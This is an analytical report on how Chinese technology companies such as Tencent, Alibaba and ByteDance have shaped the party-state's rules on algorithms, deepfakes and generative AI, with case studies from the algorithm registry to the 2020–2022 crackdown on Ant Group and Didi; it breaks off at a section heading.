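# How much Chinese technology companies shape party-state policy on AI oversight

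## Who makes AI rules in China, and what would count as company influence

China has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI). Government agencies regulate it one application at a time, with rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and, since July 2026, AI companions. The agencies answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and the party and government together are usually called the party-state. The companies subject to these rules include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance (which built TikTok), as well as younger AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. They comment on draft rules, send staff to standards committees and meet senior leaders. Some final rules have been milder than the drafts, but judging whether the companies caused the change requires knowing who else influenced the text.

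### The bodies that write the rules

Xi Jinping and the party's Politburo set the general direction. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found little sign that Xi also settles the details of AI rules, although outside observers often assume he does. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) points out that state media do not describe Xi as directing the rules, and that the rules lack the uncompromising character of policies in which he has intervened. Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left officials to work out what that meant. But nobody below Xi adopts a policy that contradicts his stated wishes, and he can decide any matter that interests him, as Sheehan says he did when the state cancelled the share offering of Jack Ma's Ant Group.

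Under the party leadership, the State Council acts as China's cabinet and the National People's Congress (NPC) passes laws. The State Council mostly promotes AI. Its main recent policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, encourages adoption in almost every industry up to 2035. The State Council has also put comprehensive AI legislation on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). For now, the detailed binding rules are in lower-level measures, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes as technology-specific administrative measures.

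The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafts most of those measures. It is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, and it signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* under that party name. It mainly controls online content, so it was the natural body to write rules on news feeds and deepfakes. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could remain the lead regulator once regulation moved on to industry and frontier research.

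The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, has since taken a larger role in AI policy. It did not sign the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms or the 2022 rule on deepfakes, but it did sign the 2023 generative AI measures. Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (2025) lists it directly after the CAC among the seven agencies that issued those measures. In May 2026 the two bodies and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents, according to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). In November 2026 an NDRC official spoke at the government's press briefing on the World AI Cooperation Organisation that China is setting up, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

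The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) also matter. MIIT handles industrial uses and standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports the ministry's count of nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026. MOST wrote early principles on AI ethics but has played a smaller part in the binding rules. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* records that both ministries sent officials to the 2024 US–China dialogue on AI, alongside the NDRC and the CAC, with the foreign ministry in the lead.

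TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns broad duties into technical instructions. The deepfake rule required companies to label synthetic content, and in August 2023 TC260 issued a practice guide on how to mark it, which the law firm HSF Kramer lists among China's AI documents.

### From draft to final text

The rule on recommendation algorithms followed the usual path. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee, in a long document on building a law-based society, called for measures on such algorithms. Sheehan credits the CAC with much of the work to get its concerns onto agendas at that level. The CAC then wrote a draft under that mandate. It often brings in outside experts to help with drafting, including scholars at think tanks that belong to MIIT or MOST.

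On 27 August 2021 the CAC alone published the draft for comment. Companies, scholars and citizens could then respond, and other ministries had to decide whether to sign it. The public sees little of the bargaining between ministries, but it can see the result in who signs the final text. The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which polices competition, all signed the final text of 31 December 2021. It took effect on 1 March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found the same sequence in the deepfake rule, with a draft from the CAC alone and a final text from several agencies. The extra signatures commit the other ministries to the rule and add their enforcement staff to the CAC's.

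Officials continue to work out what a rule requires after issuing it. The 2021 rule created the algorithm registry, a filing system for algorithms that can sway public opinion, but left officials to decide what a good filing looked like. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. When CAC officials first met companies about these filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that company representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language.

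### How companies get a hearing

Written comments on published drafts are the most visible channel of company influence, but probably not the most important. Large companies employ government relations and compliance staff who deal with regulators all year round. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding remarks that pushing back against the government is part of these employees' job. Some companies hire retired officials. Cheng and Lim also cite a study by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who examined 6,541 firm-year observations from 2007 to 2018 and found that Chinese firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed.

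Companies also supply ideas. According to Sheehan, policy researchers at the platform companies helped shape the first AI rules, along with academics, journalists and mid-level bureaucrats. Industry associations can speak for many firms at once, which helps small companies and large ones that don't want to complain under their own names.

Chinese technology companies take part in setting AI standards. Cheng and Lim report that SenseTime, a facial recognition company, represented its field in the national effort on AI standards, and that iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were invited to serve as committee members. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), SAMR told reporters in November 2026 that it had worked with leading companies and research institutions on 29 foundational international standards. Membership shows that a company had access,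 but not whether the committee adopted its wording.

A few founders have held political seats. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the National People's Congress, on subjects from the digital economy to regional development. Robin Li of Baidu, as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, asked for rules that would speed up self-driving cars, a business in which Baidu had invested heavily. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the party invited leading AI developers to high-level meetings after DeepSeek's success. At such meetings founders deal directly with the leadership, and each side can tell the other what it wants.

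Finally, a company can delay complying with a policy. Ding recalls press reports that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. No rule changed, but the scheme went without the data for a time.

### Private and state-linked companies

State shareholdings do not neatly divide Chinese technology companies into private firms that lobby the state and state firms that belong to it. Cheng and Lim collected the state's stakes, as of December 2024, in 15 companies that the government had named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. The average stake was 6.17 per cent, but ten of the companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state equity. The state held 41.6 per cent of the camera maker Hikvision, 23.72 per cent of the facial recognition company Yitu, a little over 13 per cent each of the insurer Ping An and the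 speech technology company iFlytek, and 0.56 per cent of the security company Qihoo 360.

The figures in this list cover only the parent or main operating company, so a zero does not rule out state stakes in subsidiaries. A fund that the CAC controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such "golden shares" are often about 1 per cent of a company. They often come with a seat on the board, and can carry a veto over the direction of investment or the choice of executives. Larger minority stakes work in a similar way. The state-owned operator China Mobile held about 12 per cent of iFlytek in 2021, and it nominates a director who sits on the committee that advises on long-term strategy and research priorities.

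Companies also have ties to the party-state that don't involve shares. Cheng and Lim cite a finding by Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal connection with the party-state. Government agencies are also big customers that set strict terms. Yitu's contract with a railway police bureau required the company to hand over the source code it had written for the job and keep no copy.

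Cheng and Lim conclude that the state steers these firms on strategy and leaves daily business to their managers. That is a reasonable reading of the public documents, though they concede that such documents cannot reveal every channel. Their list also predates the rise of the current leaders in large models, so it leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot. It does show that firms are "state-linked" to different degrees and that the link can carry messages in both directions. A director from a state fund can bring the party's wishes to the board and take the company's complaints back. When the fund and the company want the same thing, it may be impossible to tell which of them moved the regulator.

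### What scholars make of the process

Political scientists studied this sort of bargaining long before AI. In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the model now known as fragmented authoritarianism. In this model, authority within the state is divided, and the ministries and regions that carry out a central policy adapt it to their own goals. Policy therefore changes in small steps, through bargaining between agencies. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that outsiders had learned to take part in this bargaining. Mertha calls them policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, money and reputation in an idea and use the divisions between agencies to advance it.

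Huang Fajing made cigarette lighters in the city of Wenzhou. In 1994 an American child-safety rule cut the city's lighter exports by 70 per cent in a month, and in 2001 Huang learned that the European Union (EU) planned a similar rule. Trade officials turned him away because lighters had no strategic importance. So Huang paid for a conference, invited 17 factory owners and the press, and presented the EU's plan as another attempt by foreigners to hold China back. The story reached the premier. The commerce ministry had just set up a Fair Trade Bureau, which was looking for a first case. Huang joined the bureau's delegations to Europe, and the EU's final decision made the proposed standard's price threshold ineffective.

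Mertha chose the case because trade policy should be hard for an individual to influence, and the case shows that a minor businessman could influence it. It is weaker evidence about AI because Huang wanted the government to press a foreign regulator over a politically unimportant product. A chatbot company that wants looser content controls is asking the party to give up something it values highly.

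The model may also no longer apply under Xi, who has centralised power. The Japan Forum on International Relations notes that some scholars want to replace the model. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* instead describes the system as "flexible authoritarianism", in which leaders set broad goals and agents have freedom within limits that everyone understands. Both descriptions suggest much the same for AI rules, with room to argue over details but very little over aims.

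For *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), Scott Kennedy conducted more than 300 interviews with executives, association representatives and officials in the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. Kennedy found that companies had influenced national policy on taxes, technical standards and intellectual property, and that how they lobbied depended on their ownership and size and on their industry's concentration and technology. These differences are a reason not to treat companies as a bloc. A rule that Tencent can meet by hiring a few more compliance staff may put a start-up out of business. The interviews also date from a more relaxed period, before Xi's rise.

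Sheehan's model, the one built for AI, is a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, events in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, create a problem. Second, the ideology of Xi and the party defines what kind of problem it is. Third, scholars, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions in a "world of ideas". Fourth, the bureaucracies write the text. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Companies work mainly in the third layer, so the problem has usually been defined before they get involved, and the bureaucracies do the final drafting.

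### Telling influence from coincidence

All these models allow for company influence, but none measures it. Influence has to be judged by whether a policy differs from what it would have been had the company not acted. A company that gets what it wanted has not necessarily influenced the policy. In March 2022 Baidu's Robin Li urged the government to speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, and that August the company won permission to run fully driverless taxis in Wuhan. But Wuhan might well have issued the permits had Li said nothing, because Chinese cities compete for AI companies and local officials' careers depend partly on the results. Baidu's freedom to take its cars to another city may have mattered more than any proposal. This test can also detect influence that leaves no written record, as when drafters omit a requirement because they know that companies will fight it.

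When a rule softens between draft and final text, as the generative AI measures did in 2023, four rival explanations are possible, and the evidence for each should differ somewhat.

- **Company lobbying.** The new wording should match something that companies requested, preferably something nobody else had requested.
- **Expert advice.** The wording should turn up earlier in the work of scholars or think tanks. Sheehan could often trace provisions to such sources, and names the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology, under MIIT, as especially influential.
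- **Rivalry between ministries.** The change should fit the remit of an agency that joined late. SAMR signed the 2021 rule, which bars the use of algorithms for monopolistic practices, and did not sign the deepfake rule, which has little to do with competition.
- **The leadership's own economic aims.** Softening should appear in many policies at once and should reverse when the leaders' mood changes, whatever companies are asking for. Singer and Sheehan describe such a cycle. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China's leaders felt behind and put growth and regulatory flexibility first.

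In practice the explanations overlap. Scholars hear from companies at the same workshops where they advise regulators. A ministry in charge of industry may argue a company's case on its own initiative or at the company's prompting. Huang's campaign depended on the Fair Trade Bureau, which in turn needed a case. If a company's efforts were one of several necessary causes, the company had influence by the counterfactual test, even though it could not have won alone. Lobbying and economic aims are the hardest to separate, because companies that want lighter rules will tell leaders who want growth that lighter rules produce it.

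A claim of company influence is clearer when it specifies which decision the company changed. The company may have affected whether the state acts at all, which instrument it picks (a law, an administrative measure, a technical standard or a loose set of opinions), or the detailed terms, including how officials apply them.

Companies are in a weak position to influence whether the state regulates, because the party's own fears usually start the process. Inaction can also make companies look more influential than they are. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, one contributor observes that the state often holds back until problems become highly visible and politically salient, and has lately treated generative AI this way. A company that lobbied against a rule while the state was holding back would seem to have won, even if its lobbying had no effect. The choice of instrument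 matters to companies because it determines who drafts the rules. They have seats on standards committees but none at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

Companies have the most to offer on the detailed terms of rules, since they know what their systems can do and regulators often do not. Wording that looks trivial can matter considerably. Under one security standard for generative AI, a company may train its models on users' conversations by default, as long as users can reach the opt-out within four clicks of the main screen. If it had to ask for consent first, it would probably lose much of that data. Enforcement belongs with the detailed terms too, and local governments can be lenient. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 under a local pilot scheme, and the national aviation regulator gave its formal approval only in 2023.

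## How companies shaped the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes, 2017 to 2022

Between 2015 and 2019 the CAC let online platforms do much of their own policing, according to Sheehan. It could still punish them, as ByteDance discovered. By 2016 the company's app Toutiao, which used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users any particular values. The party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, replied the same month with an editorial arguing that the age of algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days.

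ByteDance tried to satisfy regulators with concessions, then by explaining its algorithm. After the CAC's Beijing office summoned its managers in December 2017, Toutiao replaced its social news feed with a channel promoting the party's line. In January 2018 the company held a public event at which a senior engineer explained how the algorithm worked. That April the CAC nonetheless ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing the news, but Toutiao had given that choice to software, and explaining how the software worked did not address this objection.

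The CAC also wanted to understand the technology. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private companies, state firms and universities, to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, led the committee, which invited major platform companies to its workshops. The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their choices and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 it had produced a certificate for trustworthy news recommendation systems. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations.

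Companies therefore had access well before the CAC drafted its main rules, but how they used it is unclear. The pledge to respect users' choices resembles the right the CAC gave users in 2021 to switch off recommendations. But the CAC had already put a vague version of that right into a rule on online content in December 2019, so the resemblance doesn't show whose idea it was.

### The refusal to share loan data

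The best-known case of companies defying the state in these years concerned credit records. In March 2018 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, launched Baihang, a credit-scoring company meant to cover some 460 million people without formal credit histories. *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (TechNode, 2019) reports that the bank made Tencent and Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate, shareholders in Baihang and expected them to hand over their customers' data readily, but they refused. A Baihang employee told the Financial Times that Baihang wanted names, identity and phone numbers, and records of borrowing and repayment. More than 700 other companies were supplying data by then, PYMNTS reported.

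Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alibaba and Tencent refuse to share loans data* (2019), which reproduces part of the Financial Times report, attributes the account of the refusal to two anonymous people familiar with the project. Baihang was more diplomatic in public. China Banking News quoted an executive as saying that the company was still "in communications" about sharing information.

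The companies had commercial reasons to resist giving the state their data. The data was valuable, and according to a Financial Times column carried by the NZ Herald, sharing more of it would make it harder for foreign investors to regard them as independent and might lead the United States to class them as a security threat. The column also predicted that their resistance could not succeed.

For a while, the companies did fairly well in the contest over data sharing. Martin Chorzempa and Samm Sacks, quoted in ChinAI, considered the lack of basic data sharing one of the most overlooked obstacles to China's social credit system. But the companies were losing a related contest over licences. Caixin Global's *Ant Financial, Tencent Pull Back From Credit-Scoring Business* (2019) reported that the heads of both groups had given up formal posts in the credit-scoring subsidiaries. Both companies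 called this routine. Market observers thought they were scaling back because they no longer expected a licence to score individuals.

Regulators then planned to force internet companies to share their loan data, the Taipei Times (2021) reported in January 2021, two months after Ant's share sale collapsed. By then Ant had become too large a lender for regulators to ignore. Its consumer loans stood at 1.7 trillion yuan in June 2020, or 21 per cent of all short-term consumer loans from Chinese deposit-taking institutions, according to Daily Sabah. The central bank later ordered more than a dozen companies, including Tencent and Meituan, to supply data to Baihang and a second state-backed scorer, Pudao. Some were resisting that order too, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. Platforms also kept selling data directly to banks because the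 two state-backed scorers charged more, a source close to the central bank told China Banking News.

The companies never persuaded the state to abandon the scheme, but they did influence how it was applied. They were able to do so because the central bank had relied on their shareholding in Baihang and an expectation that they would share data, when it could have ordered them to. There is no sign that the companies had asked for this approach. Nearly three years after Baihang's launch, regulators were still working out how to get the data.

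### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The clearest documented case of company influence on an AI rule concerns the rule's name. Deepfakes became a political issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days, and critics raised concerns about privacy and misinformation. In November, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online video and audio. The rules required platforms to label deepfakes clearly and remove false news, according to TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019). Sheehan thinks the rules were probably rushed and considers them vague about what they covered.

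Tencent had a good deal to lose from a harsher second attempt. It owns the messaging app WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and very successful online games, all of which could use AI-generated content. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the commercial prospects of what it called "deep synthesis". The institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific label for all AI-generated media and hurt the technology's reputation. It described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It also acknowledged fraud and election interference and accepted that some regulation might prove necessary, but urged governments to be tolerant and prudent, and not to rush.

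Tencent kept using the term "deep synthesis". That July it presented an AI white paper in Shanghai, along with an AI entertainment platform and an AI console for broadcasters (Tencent, 2020). Tencent's *腾讯人工智能白皮书* (2020) describes deep synthesis as a new source of energy for digital content and urges lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic value. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* highlighted its advice that regulators "be prudent". Three days after the launch, Tencent Research Institute published *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典，一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020), whose title says that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time. "Deep synthesis" was the Tencent researchers' own label for a clause that, in Sheehan's translation, refers to "using information technology fabrication".

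On 28 January 2022 the CAC published its draft rule on deep synthesis, the term used in the title of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). Sheehan found that the phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report and that it came into some use in policy circles over the following eighteen months. The CAC did not use the word "deepfake" in the rule, only in an accompanying article explaining that the rule responded to the Central Committee's December 2020 call for measures on deepfakes.

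This nearly meets the test for company lobbying, which is wording that a company, and nobody else, had asked for. But the route from Tencent to the CAC's drafters is unknown. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for the term, or that it spread among policy experts until the drafters picked it up. The second route is quite plausible, since the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one rule. Either would count as influence if the drafters would otherwise have used another word. They probably would have, because the Central Committee was still using "deepfakes" seven months after Tencent's report came out.

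It is much less clear that the new word made the rule milder. The final text of November 2022 requires providers to watermark everything their systems generate or edit, add a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, and review users' prompts and the results. Tools that edit faces or voices need security assessments. No earlier draft covered deepfakes alone, so nobody can say which duties, if any, Tencent's reframing removed.

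The reframing may have backfired. Regulators had been worried mostly about face-swapping. Tencent, wanting to show how many useful things the technology could do, grouped face-swapping with generated text, enhanced images and much else, and the CAC regulated the whole group. When OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after officials signed the rule, the rule already covered software that generates writing. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have intended a broad rule all along. The CAC's August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms offers some support for this, since it already covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms. But that draft also came after Tencent's report, so the report may have influenced it too.

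The Central Committee decided that the state would regulate, and Tencent had no visible effect on that decision or on the choice of a CAC administrative measure. Tencent very probably changed the name, and if it also changed the scope, it did so against its own interest.

### What companies lost in the recommendation rules

While Tencent was promoting its term, other outsiders were adding demands to the rule on recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into food delivery. About 6 million people worked as riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 per cent of the market. The article, which drew on years of surveys by Chinese labour sociologists, described how the companies' algorithms cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights and drove against traffic, and how some died.

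The article went viral. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan with eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators dismissed both as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies, led by SAMR and the CAC, told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to adopt a moderate one. A month later the CAC included a duty to protect workers in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry were the reason for including it. The CAC monitors and censors online discussion, so it tends to notice public anger early. Officials showed less sympathy for workers who organised, and police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes.

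Sheehan thinks SAMR most likely asked for the competition clause as a condition of signing. SAMR was then running an antitrust campaign against the platform companies, and no other signatory had much reason to want the clause.

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft rule, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), with its translation of the final rule, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The comparison shows more fully what happened after the comment period.

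| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whom an algorithm schedules | General duty to protect their rights | Duty names pay, rest and leave | Stricter |
| Competition | Ban on self-preferencing and improper competition, within a list of abuses | Separate article on monopolistic acts and unreasonable limits on other providers; no mention of self-preferencing | Mostly stricter |
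| Largest fine under the rule | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | Stricter |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Ban | No ban | Looser |
| Transparent ranking and search rules | Duty | Encouragement | Looser |
| Service logs | Keep for at least six months | Keep records "according to the law" | Looser on its face |

Companies lost on the points that attracted the most attention. The final text also added duties to look after elderly users and a ban on generating fake news. But it dropped or weakened several technical duties that would have been awkward to meet. These cuts are consistent with companies having complained during the comment period, but no published evidence connects them to a company's request. Lawyers in other ministries could have made the same cuts to avoid overlap with existing laws.

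The losses were also smaller in law than they look. The rule sets no fine of its own for breaking the worker or competition articles and refers such cases to other laws. Even the maximum fine, 100,000 yuan, is trivial for a company like ByteDance. The delivery platforms still took the worker clause seriously. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. It is unclear whether riders' lives improved, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remains gruelling.

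On the larger decisions, the state replaced pledges and voluntary certificates, which platform companies could accept, with a binding rule. The CAC's explanation, which CSIS quotes, left little to bargain over because it cited threats to "ideological security" and social fairness. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) records that, between the draft and the final text, nine agencies issued joint objectives for governing algorithms that stressed the responsibility of business. By then a company could hope to change little more than particular clauses.

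### The algorithm registry

The clause that created the algorithm registry, already in the August 2021 draft, attracted little notice but mattered most in the long run. Sheehan traces the earliest public call for such a registry to 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. New York City may have been a second source. It had begun to publish a directory of the algorithms its agencies used, and an expert mentioned this while the CAC was consulting on the rule. The CAC also had its own model in the registry it created for blockchain services in 2019, and Chinese officials have long kept registers of many kinds, including ones for building projects and the colour of cars.

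None of these sources was a company, and one of them was a critic of Baidu. The registry was still mild at first. Under the 2021 rule, a company files within ten working days of launching a service, so it need not wait for permission, and the CAC must accept a complete filing within 30 working days. Officials began to use the registry more like a licence only in 2023. The CAC did not need lobbying from companies to choose this mild form, because registers of this kind in China usually just create a record.

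Companies had more say over what went into the filings, because regulators needed them to explain the technology. Under the rule, each company assesses the security of its own algorithm, so officials first learn about a system from the engineers who built it. Companies also used the public filings to make a case for themselves. Meituan, for example, stated in its filing that its software produces four estimates of the delivery time and chooses the longest. Such statements are hard for outsiders to check because the CAC publishes only a small part of what it collects, to protect trade secrets.

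This dependence had limits. In its user manual for the registry, the CAC also asks companies for the datasets used in training and whether the input data includes biometric or identity information. The rule lets officials inspect algorithms and obliges companies to give them technical help and data when they do. An official who doesn't understand a system may accept the company's description or ask for more paperwork, and the CAC seems to have done both. The knowledge gap gave engineers regular access to the regulator and let them be the first to explain how their systems worked. There is no documented case from these years of their using this to get a duty removed.

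## The crackdown on technology companies and the sidelining of Jack Ma, 2020 to 2022

While the CAC was drafting its first rules on algorithms, other regulators began a much harsher campaign against the same companies. Between late 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped the largest share sale ever planned, fined Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi more than a billion dollars each, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Few of these measures concerned AI, but observers often take them as proof that Chinese companies have no influence over the state. If that were right, lobbying over AI rules would hardly matter.

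### Ant Group's share sale

Alibaba's payments affiliate wanted regulators and investors to treat it as a technology company, and in 2020 it changed its name from Ant Financial to Ant Group. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that almost 90 per cent of Ant's revenue came from financial services. Banks put up about 98 per cent of the money for the loans it arranged, so Ant stood to lose little if borrowers defaulted. Regulation as a financial company would have forced it to hold more capital. It would also have hurt the share price, because investors valued technology companies at about four times as much as banks, relative to profits.

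The central bank had been working on stricter capital and risk rules for such companies since 2018, because it would have to rescue any banks that got into trouble. It also had reason to worry about online lending. In 2015 the lending platform Ezubao turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that had cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan, and angry investors protested in 34 cities. But the securities regulator fast-tracked Ant's listing to boost the technology stock market that China had set up in Shanghai to lure companies home from New York. The share sale would have valued Ant at about 320 billion dollars, more than JPMorgan Chase.

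On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant priced its shares, Jack Ma addressed bankers and regulators at the Bund Summit in Shanghai. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) reported that he attacked "outdated supervision" for stifling innovation. In the full speech, translated by the newsletter Interconnected, Ma argued that the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital and risk, suited Europe's ageing financial systems, whereas China's trouble was that it barely had a financial system. He said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral instead of using data to judge who would repay. Using data this way was Ant's business model. Ma admitted that he had hesitated to speak, and he twice cited Xi in support of his argument.

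Zhang reads the speech as a last attempt to head off tighter regulation, but it had the opposite effect. Financial regulators took the matter to the top leadership, and a newspaper affiliated with the central bank rebutted Ma point by point. On 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face similar regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange halted the share sale the next day, 48 hours before trading was due to start. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi had personally made the decision.

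In December regulators told Ant to separate its payment service from its lending, meet strict capital requirements and become a financial holding company, a status it had tried to avoid. Ma disappeared from public view for several months, according to the HKU Bulletin (2022). In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of the voting rights would fall from more than half to about 6 per cent, leaving no shareholder in control. Zhang told The Wire China that the change was meant to stop any one person from controlling Ant, a lesson the central bank had drawn from scandals at other private financial groups. Ma visited a school in Hangzhou that March after a long stay abroad, and in 2025 he attended a symposium that Xi held for entrepreneurs.

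### Alibaba's antitrust fine

Alibaba's dispute with the market regulator, SAMR, began before Ma's speech. The company wanted merchants on its shopping sites to stay off rival sites, a practice that Chinese critics called "choose one from two". Its competitor JD.com complained to the antitrust authorities in 2015. They used weaker laws that carried small fines, and companies paid the fines and continued the practice. TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021) records that in October 2019 Alibaba's head of public relations called the subject "a non-issue". The following month SAMR reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that the practice was illegal.

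On 24 December 2020 SAMR announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba in a one-sentence statement. The company's shares fell by more than 13 per cent on the next trading day, a loss of over 100 billion dollars, according to Zhang's interview with Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, or about 2.8 billion dollars. The fine was 4 per cent of the company's 2019 sales in China of 455.712 billion yuan, according to *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, Pekingnology's translation of the decision.

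Alibaba waived its rights to comment, defend itself and have a hearing, so SAMR could issue its decision four days after presenting its objections, as Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* explains. The company had 60 days to appeal but accepted the fine at once, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021). It also had to send SAMR compliance reports for several years, DW reported. Its shares rose by 7 per cent after the penalty, presumably because investors had feared worse. The law allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of sales, so giving in may have been a sensible way to limit the damage.

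Even in these months, companies seem to have won some concessions on the details of regulation. SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines for platforms, published in November 2020, would have let it skip defining the relevant market in difficult cases and count a platform's data as a reason to classify the platform as an "essential facility". Both provisions would have made cases easier to prove. The final guidelines of February 2021 dropped them and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. Zhang thinks the companies' opposition appears to have succeeded. That is plausible, although independent competition lawyers might also have objected to letting a regulator skip a step as basic as defining the market. The changes did little to help Alibaba, because SAMR defined a market in its decision and still found against the company.

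### Didi and the tutoring companies

Didi wanted to raise money in New York quickly, but the CAC reportedly urged it to postpone the listing and first carry out a thorough cybersecurity review. Chinese officials were worried about sensitive data crossing borders, partly because American regulators were pressing Chinese companies for their audit papers. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity investigation, and then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars.

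Didi had treated the regulator's advice as optional, much as Tencent and Ant had treated the central bank's expectation that they would share loan data. In both episodes, the companies got their way for a while because the state had relied on informal pressure. Soon after Didi listed, the CAC turned its advice into a rule that companies with large amounts of data must pass a security review before listing abroad. Zhang told The Wire China that a government director with a "golden share" could in principle veto such a listing from inside the company.

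The tutoring companies had even fewer options. In July 2021 the party's Central Committee and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit organisations, and barred them from raising money on stock markets or from foreign investors. The policy aimed to reduce the pressure on pupils and the cost to parents. Any lobbying by the companies failed to save their business. Singer and Sheehan cite the decision as a sign that the government would destroy an industry worth tens of billions of dollars for ideological control. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to showing that companies cannot influence whether the state acts.

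### How earlier lobbying may have led to the crackdown

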